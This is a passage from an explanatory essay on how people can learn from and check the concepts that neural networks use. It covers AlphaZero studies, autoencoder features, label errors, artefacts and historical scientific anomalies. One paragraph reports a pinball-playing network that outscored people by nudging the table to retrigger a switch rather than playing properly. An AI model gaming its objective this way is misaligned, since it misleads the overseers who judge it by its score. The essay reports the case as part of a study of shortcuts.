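| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The last figure is uncertain. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives it as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version lists 7 of 15. Its counts give a rise of 9 percentage points, but it still reports a rise of 6.

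Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2. The journal version gives the average improvement as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because the reported mix of gains and losses implies one of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. With the larger standard error, the improvement is probably still more than chance, but the evidence for it is weaker.

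A larger problem is that the experiment had no control group. The grandmasters might have improved because they had warmed up, or because the first solutions taught them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. The earlier test on AlphaZero's student had a suitable control, in which the student trained on random positions. Comparing the grandmasters with a similar group who studied unrelated AlphaZero solutions would have shown whether the particular concepts mattered.

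The study also counted a grandmaster's move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's moves are usually very good, but a position may have two equally good moves, as the disagreement between training runs suggests. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

The puzzles also suggest what a machine-only concept in chess is like. In one, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. By the usual count this exchanges 9 points for 6, but the pawn's advance had exposed Black's king, and White came out better. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would have been losing.

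Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised them. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero places less weight than people do on the value of pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. This fits the modest version of the argument about machine concepts, in which people and machines share many concepts but weight them differently. It is weaker support for the version in which machines have concepts made of unfamiliar parts.

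### Shuffling the starting position

Researchers have also used chess to test whether concepts that people and models seem to share hold up in unfamiliar conditions. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are useless, but ideas such as controlling the centre still apply. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead, but plays Chess960 much closer to amateur level. The researchers trained probes to recognise six human concepts in ordinary positions, then tested the probes on 240 expert-labelled Chess960 positions.

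The probes did worse on every concept. The accuracy of one kind of probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for a knight on a secure advanced square, and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. The paper gives the overall drop as 10–20%, but its detailed results show falls of between 1 and 12 percentage points. The human concepts were also easier to read from early layers than from late ones, where accuracy was typically 50–65%.

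Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, and that its representations become more alien as it gets closer to choosing a move. The network plays the variant badly, which gives the first conclusion some support. Boge's functional proxies would fail in the same way outside familiar tasks. But most of the accuracy survived the shuffling, which pure memorisation would not explain. Some of the loss may also come from the probes, which, like the network, had learned from ordinary positions.

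The fall in the late layers is harder to interpret. Layers near the output don't have to retain every fact about the position, so a concept may become unreadable there because the network has already used it. McGrath and colleagues found that one of Stockfish's measures was readable in AlphaZero's early layers but not in the last of its main layers, and that the measure had almost no weight in the program's evaluation. Both findings can be explained without assuming that an alien concept replaced the human one.

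### The case for new words

The grandmasters learned from examples, because nobody had words for what AlphaZero was doing. The researchers' best short label for one concept was roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warned that any label would oversimplify. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should coin new words for machine concepts, and for human concepts they want machines to understand.

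A useful word leaves out enough detail to apply in many situations, but keeps enough to be informative. New words can also combine with old ones, as "house" does with "boat" in "houseboat". An invented name can also remind people to check what a machine concept covers, whereas a familiar name can lead them to make the common mistake of assuming they already know. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron", which can lead people to assume that the unit responds to exactly what they mean by sentiment.

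The paper answers four opposing views:

- **Larger models will come to share human concepts anyway.** It replies that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but will widen as they overtake them.
- **Existing words are enough.** It accepts that a long description may be possible for any concept, but says that long descriptions are too cumbersome to think and talk with.
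- **A complete map of a network's parts would explain it.** It replies that this becomes impractical for large networks. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm and still don't understand the worm.
- **Understanding should be exact, with no abstraction.** It replies that nobody would analyse a network atom by atom, so every explanation has to choose some level of detail.

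The first reply is weaker than it sounds, because a machine can outplay people by calculating further with the same concepts, so better performance doesn't by itself imply stranger ones. On the second reply, if people can describe any machine concept at length, then machine concepts can be translated and new words are a convenience. That convenience still matters a good deal, because chess players could replace "fork" with "a move that attacks two pieces at once" every time, but they would find it harder to build further ideas on it.

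### Asking for a "lack" answer

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small Google language model. Such a model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The researchers adjusted only the new word's embedding until requests using the word produced responses like those in a set of examples.

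For one invented word, the examples were single-sentence answers. Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the examples averaged 1.2, and using the new word closed 98% of this gap. Across seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the examples.

In an early, informal version of the experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the invented word that produced single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma named three ingredients and added "Repeat". The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never been given the invented word. Its median reply fell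 from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems to people unrelated to the original but has a similar effect on models.

Most such synonyms were much weaker. The synonym Gemma gave most often closed only 25% of the gap on average, and the best one closed 39%. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer produced somewhat more flattery, and asking for a "tiny" one produced somewhat more wrong answers. "Detailed", which Gemma gave as a synonym for the word that meant long answers, made its answers slightly shorter.

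The researchers didn't test how people would respond to a request for a "lack answer". Some might well guess that it meant a short one. Gemma and Gemini also come from the same company, so they may have learned the association from similar training. In any case, they share an unfamiliar word for brevity, a concept people already have, much as the faint patterns that help networks recognise deer are new cues for a familiar category.

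Another of the invented words came closer to naming a machine concept. Its examples were answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer, which people cannot easily judge by reading. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time when the researchers asked for this kind of answer using the new word, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the request instead. People can therefore use a word for something a model measures before they can say what it consists of, much as doctors could refer to "the scans that precede heart attacks".

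The same study also partly supports the view that existing words are enough. The researchers asked Gemma a series of questions about each invented word, and a stronger model turned the answers into a description in ordinary English. These descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, nearly as much as the invented words. But people chose the seven concepts, so ordinary English was likely to describe them well.

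### Sparse autoencoders

To name a machine concept, researchers first have to find it, and superposition makes this difficult because a single unit may take part in many features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It takes a representation **x** from the first network, converts it into a longer list of numbers **z**, most of them zero, and then uses **z** to produce a reconstruction **x̂** of the original. In a common version, training minimises

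‖**x̂** − **x**‖² + *λ*‖**z**‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values in **z**, and a larger *λ* pushes more of them to zero. In the earlier pentagon example, with five features stored in two units, a successful autoencoder would have five entries in **z**. For the representation (0.31, 0.95), these would show the second feature as fully present and the other four as absent.

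Researchers, or a language model they use, name the autoencoder's features by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and describing what those inputs have in common. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect, a simple probe on the original representation generally works as well as these features or better, partly because the autoencoder's reconstruction loses information.

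In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that autoencoders are more useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. In one application, researchers trained an autoencoder on representations of news headlines, picked out the features that predicted how many readers a headline attracted, and had a language model describe them. Anyone can then test a description by labelling headlines for the concept and checking whether it predicts readership, which should reveal the problem if the autoencoder was unreliable.

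An "unknown" concept here can be a familiar one whose effect was not known. The position paper gives the example of a researcher who understands surprise but did not know that surprising headlines attract more clicks. Because the method describes features in ordinary language, it is best at finding human concepts where researchers did not expect them. A feature with no good description is more likely to be given a misleading name or discarded.

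### Checking features against butterflies

Researchers can check such features against biological facts that the autoencoder never received. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) applied the method to *Heliconius* butterflies, some of whose subspecies mimic one another. They trained an autoencoder on representations from a general-purpose image model, without labelling any traits, and ranked its features by how well each separated two subspecies.

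For the ranking, they compared every butterfly of one subspecies with every butterfly of the other. With ten of each, there are 100 pairs. If a feature is stronger in the first subspecies in 95 of these pairs, its score is 2 × |0.95 − 0.5|, or 0.9. Scores range from 0 for a useless feature to 1 for a perfect one. The top-ranked features consistently included some that matched traits biologists already use to tell the subspecies apart. In photographs of fish, other features matched body parts such as the head and dorsal fin.

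These are rediscoveries, and Beattie and colleagues leave the search for unknown traits to future work. Rediscovery was a sensible place to start, because nobody could have checked the answers to a new question. But it can't show how often a highly ranked feature that matches no known trait would be a real trait rather than a product of the lighting or how collectors mounted the specimens.

The method can also miss concepts. In a collection of everyday scenes, a basic autoencoder had a reasonably good feature for only 26% of the categories people had labelled. The older methods had one for 8% or less. Still, a method that misses most known categories would probably miss many unknown ones too.

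### Whether the same features return

Retraining an autoencoder can produce a different set of features, even if only its random starting weights change. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) acknowledge this finding but argue that many features are more stable than it suggests. In their theory, a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common.

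They compare this to inventing a small vocabulary. Someone whose window looks out on a tree beside a pavement could save effort with a single word for both, but would then find it hard to describe a tree anywhere else. Separate words are more useful, so people who see different things should still end up with many of the same words.

If the theory is right, features found by a small autoencoder should reappear in larger ones. In tests on two language models, about 70% of the features from autoencoders with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to about 131,000 entries. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With an older method, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly zero and never more than 15%.

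These results make it less likely that most features are accidents of one autoencoder. But every autoencoder in a comparison analysed the same language model's representations, so a feature that reappears every time could still be a quirk of that model rather than something that exists outside it. The theory also implies that rare features are recovered last, and a pattern that people have overlooked may well be rare. Researchers who discard every feature that doesn't reappear might therefore lose some discoveries, but if they keep them all, they will have many accidents to investigate.

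## What a flagged anomaly can turn out to be

Some of the strange features and verdicts that models produce are accidents, some come from mistakes in the data, and a few may be discoveries. These cases are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use "anomaly" for three different things.

### Outliers, disagreements and conflicts with theory

In data analysis, an anomaly is usually an outlier, a data point that is rare under some model of the data. Foorthuis (2020), in *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies*, shows that such points can be rare in different ways. A height of 246 centimetres is unusual by itself. A height of 180 centimetres and an age of ten are each ordinary, but a ten-year-old who is 180 centimetres tall is unusual.

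In machine learning, the interesting case is often one where a model's prediction differs from the label a person gave. The input doesn't have to be an outlier. For example, a model may classify a clear, ordinary photograph of a dog correctly when someone has labelled it "cat".

Philosophers of science use "anomaly" for an observation that conflicts with what the accepted theory predicts. One of Foorthuis's examples is the orbit of Mercury, which Newton's physics predicted slightly wrongly and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained. This kind of anomaly can lead to a new theory, and it does not have to be rare. Astronomers found the same discrepancy whenever they measured Mercury's orbit carefully enough.

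### Rare events and wrong models

A rare event is not evidence against a theory that predicts such events about as often as they occur. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of machine learning in physics, gives the example of gravitational waves from merging black holes. Detectors rarely register these waves, but they register them about as often as theory predicts, which supports the theory.

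Suppose a theory predicts that one star in a million will flare on a given night. A survey of 50 million stars should then catch about 50 flares, give or take about 7. Every flaring star is an outlier, but a count of 50 supports the theory. A count of 500 would conflict with it, and so would a count of zero, even though that survey would contain no outliers. Flares could also conflict with the theory by having the wrong colour, or by occurring in stars that should never flare.

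A theory that fails in this way may be misspecified, which means that it does not contain the process that really produced the data. Most models have adjustable numbers, such as a coin's chance of heads, so each model is a family of possible processes. Let *θ* stand for the adjustable numbers, Θ for all the values they may take, *P*(*θ*) for the process at one setting, and *P*₀ for the real process. The model is misspecified if

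*P*₀ ∉ { *P*(*θ*) : *θ* ∈ Θ }.

Sometimes no setting of the model can reproduce the real process. For example, a machine might lay down coins that alternate between heads and tails, while an observer's model assumes that each coin falls independently. Setting the chance of heads to one half gives the right share of heads, but no setting makes the coins alternate.

The observer could discover this error by looking at the order of the coins. Other errors cannot be detected from the data, because the definition covers causes as well as observations. A model in which falling barometers cause storms might match every weather record, but it would still be misspecified, since tampering with a barometer does not change the weather. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues therefore hold that no test can confirm that a model is correctly specified.

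A theory can conflict with the data and still be right. To compare a theory of particles with data, physicists also need a model of the detector, approximate calculations, assumptions about noise and, increasingly, a trained network. A fault in any of these can look like a fault in the theory. Physicists hope to find faults in the theory, and they try to design analyses that the other faults cannot distort.

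### Five possible origins

The same flag can have very different causes. A network might flag certain spine scans as belonging to patients who will need surgery, although radiologists see nothing unusual in them.

| Origin | What might have happened | Distinguishing mark |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A few patients who needed surgery happened to have similar scans | The link fades in new scans from the same hospital |
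| Recording error | A clerk attached the scans to the wrong patients' records | The puzzle disappears once someone corrects the records |
| Shortcut | The hospital used one scanner for its most serious cases | The link holds at that hospital but fails at others |
| Artefact | The imaging software drew faint ripples beside sharp edges in the spine | The pattern changes with the software, although the spine does not |
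| Real pattern without a concept | The tissue had begun to change in a way no doctor has described | The pattern survives a change of hospital and software, and predicts other facts about the patients |

Researchers can seldom tell an anomaly's origin from the flagged data alone. A recorded height of 246 centimetres might belong to an exceptionally tall person, or a clerk might have meant to type 146. For this reason, Foorthuis does not classify outliers by cause. An anomaly can also have more than one origin. If one scanner's software produces ripples in its images and that scanner is used for the sickest patients, the ripples are an artefact that a network can also use as a shortcut to predict how sick a patient is.

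### Chance

Anyone who examines enough patterns will find some that look significant by luck. In 2015, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, saw more pairs of photons at one energy than they expected. The excess was 3.9 standard deviations. Luck would produce an excess that large at any one energy about once in 20,000 tries, but across 1,000 independent energies, the probability of at least one would be nearly 5%. The excess disappeared when the physicists collected more data.

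Cruz-Martinez and colleagues explain that particle physicists usually wait for 5 standard deviations, or about a three in ten million probability of a result at least that strong arising by chance, because many weaker results have faded in the same way. Researchers who search a network's features face the same problem. If they check 100,000 features for a link with a disease, and each unrelated feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing their test, they should expect about 100 false links.

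### Wrong labels

A model can also disagree with a label because the label is wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, and people then checked the flagged labels. The paper estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of a test set's labels were wrong.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how the share of wrong labels rises as more models disagree with the label. The study used 50,000 ImageNet pictures that people had since relabelled from scratch.

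| Pictures | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All pictures | 11.1% |
| Pictures whose label one standard network contradicted | 28% |
| Pictures whose label all 66 networks contradicted | 61% |

When every network disagreed with a label, that was good evidence that the label was wrong, but not proof. A further 26% of the pictures in the last row had a correct label but showed several objects, so the networks may have identified a different one. Only 11% were the hard cases someone might be looking for, with a correct label and a single kind of object that every network misclassified.

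The figures also imply that the 66 networks unanimously contradicted only about a fifth of the wrong labels. For the rest, at least one network gave the same wrong answer as the label. Whether a label is wrong is also partly a matter of judgment. Two separate efforts to relabel these pictures agreed only 86% of the time on whether the original label was right.

Researchers who assume that a picture is hard because models fail on it can end up collecting mislabeled pictures. ImageNet-Hard, a difficult test set, was built from pictures that one model misclassified in all 324 croppings. Guo found that 32% of the pictures it took from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures from those that models had failed on. One annotator found about 10% of its labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

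When annotators have to draw a box around every object in a picture, their most common mistake is to leave objects out. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-annotate four collections of pictures. The number of annotated objects rose by 40% in COCO, which contains everyday scenes, and by 60% in KITTI, which contains street scenes.

Most of the added objects were small, crowded or partly hidden, and the original annotators had deliberately skipped some regions. If we count only objects at least 40 pixels tall that the new annotators were confident about, the missing ones amount to 7.3% of the original total in COCO and 2.4% in KITTI. Even so, a system that reports a car where the label shows nothing may be right. Automatic methods for finding such mistakes had done well on artificial errors but did poorly on these real ones.

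### Shortcuts

A shortcut can persist despite larger samples and corrected labels because it does predict the answer in the data at hand. Boge describes an example from particle physics. Physicists often train networks to recognise a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions, and the simulation has to give the particle some mass. A network can then learn to detect that mass instead of other signs of the particle.

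Such a network would do well on further simulations, but it might miss the real particle if its mass differed from the assumed one. It might also flag ordinary collisions that matched the assumed mass. Physicists can penalise a network during training when its answers depend on the mass, but only if they already suspect that mass is the problem.

### Artefacts

An artefact is a systematic pattern that an instrument or method creates by interacting with the world. Buckner argues that a feature can be an artefact, whereas researchers who debate adversarial examples have often assumed that it must be either signal or noise. Unlike noise, an artefact recurs under the same conditions and can carry information. For instance, a lens flare in a photograph shows where a light was and how bright, but the flare's shape and colours depend as much on the lens as on the light.

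An artefact can even predict something perfectly. Buckner used to cycle through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged arc spreading across the field of vision. Buckner had no other auras in Germany, so having one there always meant being in that forest. Nobody would call the aura a property of the trees, though, and a medicine could have prevented it without changing the forest.

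The Doppler shift shows how an artefact can become a measurement. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, because the sound waves bunch up ahead of the train and spread out behind it. Suppose the horn sounds at 400 cycles a second, the train travels at 34 metres a second and sound travels at 340. A person beside the track hears 400 × 340/(340 − 34), or about 444 cycles a second, as the train approaches, and 400 × 340/(340 + 34), or about 364, as it leaves.

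A listener who didn't know about the Doppler effect might conclude that the train's horn had changed, when the real change was in the pitch reaching the listener's ear. That change can be used to calculate the train's speed, since the ratio of 1.22 between the two pitches means that the train is moving at a tenth of the speed of sound. Weather forecasters use Doppler shifts in radar signals to measure the movement of rain.

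### Checkerboards in generated pictures

Neural networks also produce artefacts. Early networks that generated pictures often covered them with a faint checkerboard. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced this pattern to the way the networks enlarged an image. Each point in a small image contributed to a square of pixels in a larger one. If the squares are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, the pixels along one row alternate between being in one square and being in two. In two dimensions the effects multiply, so some pixels are in four squares and others in only one.

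A network could in principle learn weights that cancel the uneven overlap, but in practice networks had difficulty cancelling it completely. The researchers found the checkerboard even in the output of untrained networks with random weights, so the training pictures could not have caused it. It disappeared when they enlarged the image by ordinary resizing and then applied a standard layer.

The same unevenness can arise when researchers calculate how much each pixel affects a classifier's answer. Some pixels matter far more than their neighbours for no good reason. Odena and colleagues suggested that this might make adversarial examples worse, but did not investigate it.

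### An overshoot that locates a jump

The Gibbs phenomenon is an artefact that mathematicians understand completely. It arises when someone builds a signal with a sudden jump out of smooth waves. Gottlieb, Jung and Kim (2011), in *A Review of David Gottlieb’s Work*, use a signal that is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. The sum of waves that approximates it is

(4/π) × [ sin(π*x*) + sin(3π*x*)/3 + sin(5π*x*)/5 + … ].

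The sum rises above 1 just to the right of the jump, then settles. The jump is 2 high, so a peak of 1.18 overshoots by 0.18/2, or 9% of the jump.

| Waves added together | Highest value | Distance of the peak from the jump | Overshoot as a share of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.273 | 0.5 | 13.7% |
| 5 | 1.182 | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 1.180 | 0.05 | 9.0% |
| 100 | 1.179 | 0.005 | 8.9% |

Adding waves moves the peak towards the jump, but the overshoot never falls below about 8.95% of the jump, the limit given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gibbs phenomenon*. The sum still approaches the correct value at any fixed point away from the jump.

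For a large class of signals, the overshoot occurs at jumps and nowhere else, so it reliably shows where a jump is. With ten waves, the sum has a peak at 0.05 and a matching trough at −0.05, and the jump lies halfway between them. But treating the peak and trough as the signal's true levels would overstate the jump's height, giving 2.36 instead of 2.

Whether the overshoot counts as an error therefore depends on the purpose. In an electrical recording of the heart, the overshoot could help mark when each beat begins, but it could cause a serious mistake if someone used the peak voltage to set a pacemaker. In scans of the spine, the same effect can produce a line that looks like a fluid-filled cavity in the spinal cord, so a network that flagged these scans would have found a systematic effect rather than a disease.

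People who understand the overshoot can correct for it. When many waves are added to approximate a single jump, dividing the jump's apparent height by 1.179 gives its true height. David Gottlieb and Chi-Wang Shu showed that the distorted sum of waves still contains enough information to recover an accurate signal.

Some definitions count only unwanted patterns as artefacts. As Buckner points out, the many lens flares in J. J. Abrams's first *Star Trek* film would then not be artefacts, because the director intended them. It is clearer to define artefacts by their origin and decide separately whether each one is a nuisance.

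Defining them by origin also has a problem, since human colour vision too depends on how an instrument interacts with the world. A photograph of a dress looked blue to some people and gold to others, depending on the lighting they unconsciously assumed. People usually still rely on colour, but they have long experience of when it misleads them and no such experience with the features of a neural network.

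### Ensembles, containments and three cuts

It is still unclear whether the faint patterns that help networks label photographs are artefacts. Goh (2019) showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that features can count as useful and non-robust for quite different reasons.

An ensemble combines many fragile features, each nearly useless alone. If 101 faint patterns each indicate the right label 55% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among them is right about 84% of the time. But a tiny change to the picture can still flip the vote by reversing many of the patterns at once.

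A containment mixes a good feature with a bad one. In the earlier example, a feature based on outline had a usefulness of 0.8, and a tiny change could shift it by at most 0.1. If we add a meaningless pattern that a tiny change can shift by 2, and rescale the sum to a variance of 1, the mixture has a usefulness of 0.8/√2, or 0.57. A tiny change to the meaningless part can lower this by 2/√2, or 1.41, to −0.85. The mixture therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although its only useful part, the outline feature, is robust.

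Ilyas and colleagues replied that containments could not explain their shifted-label experiment. If the features had been containments, altering an image would have reversed only the meaningless part of the mixture and left the outline unchanged. A new network would then have learned to connect the outline with the wrong label and failed on ordinary photographs. It succeeded, as Goh acknowledged, so it must have learned something else, possibly ensembles. Goh also noted that nobody had a concise definition that would separate containments from ensembles.

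Buckner thinks mature sciences might want to keep ensembles, which may resemble textures that people cannot recognise. He describes an ensemble's combined feature as robust, but in Goh's construction it is useful and still fragile. Scientists have little reason to keep a containment, because the robust feature inside it does the same job better.

Buckner proposes to sort a network's features with three successive cuts:

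1. Separate features that predict reliably from those that do not, for instance by testing them on data the network has not seen.
2. Among the predictive features, separate those that people can make out from those they cannot.
3. Among the features people cannot make out, separate artefacts from patterns in the data that only non-human processing can detect.

Buckner would treat the artefacts with more suspicion until researchers have a theory of how they arise. It makes sense to ask the easiest question first, but none of the questions divides features as cleanly as it seems to. Shortcuts pass the first unless the new data come from a different setting. The answer to the second can change as people learn, as it may have when the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves. Answering the third requires knowing which patterns a given kind of network creates, which researchers have seldom worked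 out as fully as they did for checkerboards. The third also sorts features by origin rather than usefulness, so it would class a Doppler shift as an artefact even though forecasters rely on it.

### Real patterns without a concept

People sometimes describe a real pattern accurately long before they have the concepts to explain it. In the 1880s, Johann Balmer and Johannes Rydberg found formulas for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. Rydberg's formula gives the wavelength *λ* of each colour as

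1/*λ* = *R* × (1/*n*² − 1/*m*²),

where *R* is a constant of about 10.97 million per metre, and *n* and *m* are whole numbers with *m* the larger. For *n* = 2 and *m* = 3, the wavelength is about 656 billionths of a metre, which is a red line in hydrogen's spectrum. For *n* = 2 and *m* = 4, it is about 486 billionths, a blue-green one.

Nobody at the time knew what the whole numbers stood for. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that they label the energy levels of an atom, and that the atom emits light when an electron drops from one level to another. According to Boge, Bohr later said the formula had been a major influence on this idea. Even before Bohr explained the formula, physicists had good reason to take it seriously, because it also fitted lines that nobody had used to construct it. Setting *n* to 1, for example, gives a series of ultraviolet lines that physicists observed in the early twentieth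 century.

A feature inside a network could be in the same position as Rydberg's whole numbers. It would be harder to recognise, though, because it may depend on thousands of weights, whereas Rydberg's formula was short enough for any physicist to examine.

### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

When a network succeeds and nobody can see why, people can err in two opposite ways. One is to mistake a shortcut for insight, as audiences did when they believed the horse Clever Hans could do arithmetic. Boge describes a network that learned to play computer pinball and outscored people. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues calculated which parts of the screen affected its decisions and found that the flippers hardly mattered. The network moved the ball near a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled over the switch repeatedly.

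This was a legitimate way to score in the computer game, but on a real pinball table the nudging would soon have ended the turn. Judged by its score alone, the network would have seemed to understand pinball better than people do. The researchers could discover the trick because they knew how pinball works and could recognise each part of the screen. Scientists often lack such knowledge about the data they give to a network.

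The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real insight as an error. This is more likely in what Boge calls the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, where a network succeeds by using real features that no scientist has a concept of. Scientists then could not understand why the network succeeded or build a theory from those features. Boge worries mainly about this loss of understanding, but people may also wrongly reject a result they cannot understand.

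A 2020 experiment by Raban Iten and colleagues, which Boge discusses, shows why the problem would be hard to solve. They trained a network to predict the movement of a simulated pendulum and made it compress its observations into three numbers. One number tracked how quickly friction slows the pendulum, and another the strength of the force that pulls it back. The third hardly varied, because two were enough to make the predictions.

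The researchers could interpret these numbers because they already knew which physical quantities to compare them with. If a network's predictions depended on a quantity that no physicist had defined, researchers would have nothing to compare it with. Boge adds that a system with real concepts might be able to explain such a quantity, whereas one with only functional proxies might give explanations that sound like nonsense. Researchers who had seen many networks succeed by tricks like the pinball player's could easily dismiss the network as another Clever Hans.

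## Past anomalies that led to discoveries, and those that were errors

Scientists could believe an error or dismiss a discovery long before neural networks existed. Some past anomalies are documented in detail, including what scientists first suspected, which checks they made and what settled the matter.

### Uranus and Mercury

William Herschel discovered the planet Uranus in 1781. Earlier astronomers had recorded its position 17 times, mistaking it for a star, so the known positions soon covered much of its orbit. These positions did not fit the path predicted by Newton's law of gravity, even after astronomers allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. The discrepancy almost vanished around 1830, then grew larger than ever.

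*The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes how astronomers eliminated most of the explanations for why Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled tables of the planet's motion, blamed the old observations, but new ones soon disagreed with the tables too. A comet might have struck Uranus around 1781, but one collision could not explain a discrepancy that kept changing. Neither a massive moon nor a medium that slowed the planet fitted the data, which spanned more than a century. The remaining possibilities were that Newton's law failed so far from the Sun or that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus.

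Urbain Le Verrier, a French astronomer, trusted Newton's law of gravitation and worked backwards from the discrepancies in Uranus's orbit to the position of a planet that would cause them. He guessed the planet's distance using a rule of thumb about the spacing of planets. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle searched the area from Berlin, reading out the positions of stars while Heinrich d'Arrest checked them against a new chart. They found one that was not on the chart, and by the next night it had moved. Le Verrier had predicted a longitude of 325°58′, and the planet, later named Neptune, was at 326°57′, about one degree away. James Challis had observed it three times from Cambridge that summer without recognising it as a planet.

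Le Verrier also studied Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun slowly circles the Sun. In 1859 he calculated that the other planets should move this point by 527 arcseconds a century, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The observed shift was 38 arcseconds larger. Simon Newcomb later corrected the excess to 43 arcseconds a century, a rate at which a full circle would take about three million years.

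*A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) recounts how Le Verrier again inferred unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun. A single planet would have to be about as heavy as Mercury, and he thought people would already have noticed something so bright during an eclipse. He therefore favoured a ring of small bodies, until a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had seen a spot moving across the Sun. Le Verrier questioned the doctor in person, was convinced, and named the planet Vulcan.

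Nobody saw Lescarbault's planet again. During an eclipse in 1878, James Watson reported two strange objects near the Sun, and Lewis Swift, watching from another place, seemed to confirm one of them. Once both men had corrected their positions, the sightings no longer matched, so Swift's report no longer supported Watson's. A rival pointed out that Watson had marked the positions by hand on paper circles, in a hurry and in dim light, and had probably seen two known stars. At an eclipse in 1908, cameras built for the search recorded 300 stars, all already known. An observatory note, *Search for Intramercurial Bodies*, concluded that any undiscovered bodies would probably have to be small and faint.

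Other astronomers tried changing the law of gravity. Under Newton's law, the force falls with the square of the distance, and in 1894 Asaph Hall proposed a power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. This accounted for Mercury but gave the wrong motion for the Moon. In November 1915, Albert Einstein calculated an excess of 43 arcseconds from his general theory of relativity, which he had not adjusted to fit Mercury. The theory also predicted how much the Sun would bend passing starlight, and British expeditions confirmed this at an eclipse in 1919. *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (Ni, 2005) gives a more recent measurement of Mercury's excess as 42.98 arcseconds, give or take 0.04.

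*The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) contrasts an anomaly in Uranus's orbit, which led to the discovery of Neptune, with one in Mercury's orbit, which led to new physics. Both anomalies were real, and Le Verrier explained both by proposing an unseen planet. Nothing about the anomalies showed which kind of explanation was right. Astronomers could tell only by looking for the planets. They found Neptune in one night, but still hadn't found Vulcan, the planet proposed near Mercury, after half a century.

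### Noise in a radio antenna

In 1963, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson began preparing a horn-shaped antenna at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey for radio astronomy. Radio astronomers express the strength of noise as the temperature of an object that would emit it, measured in kelvins (degrees Celsius above absolute zero). In his Nobel lecture, *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation* (1978), Wilson recalls that they expected 3.3 kelvins, with 2.3 from the atmosphere and 1 from the antenna's walls and the ground, but the first clear recording showed about 7.5.

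Engineers at the same laboratory had already measured about 3 kelvins of excess noise in two earlier systems, but they paid little attention because it was smaller than their experimental error. Penzias and Wilson's method was better because they could switch their receiver between the antenna and a reference source cooled by liquid helium. This showed that the extra noise came from the antenna or something beyond it. They then tested the possible sources.

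| Suspected source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
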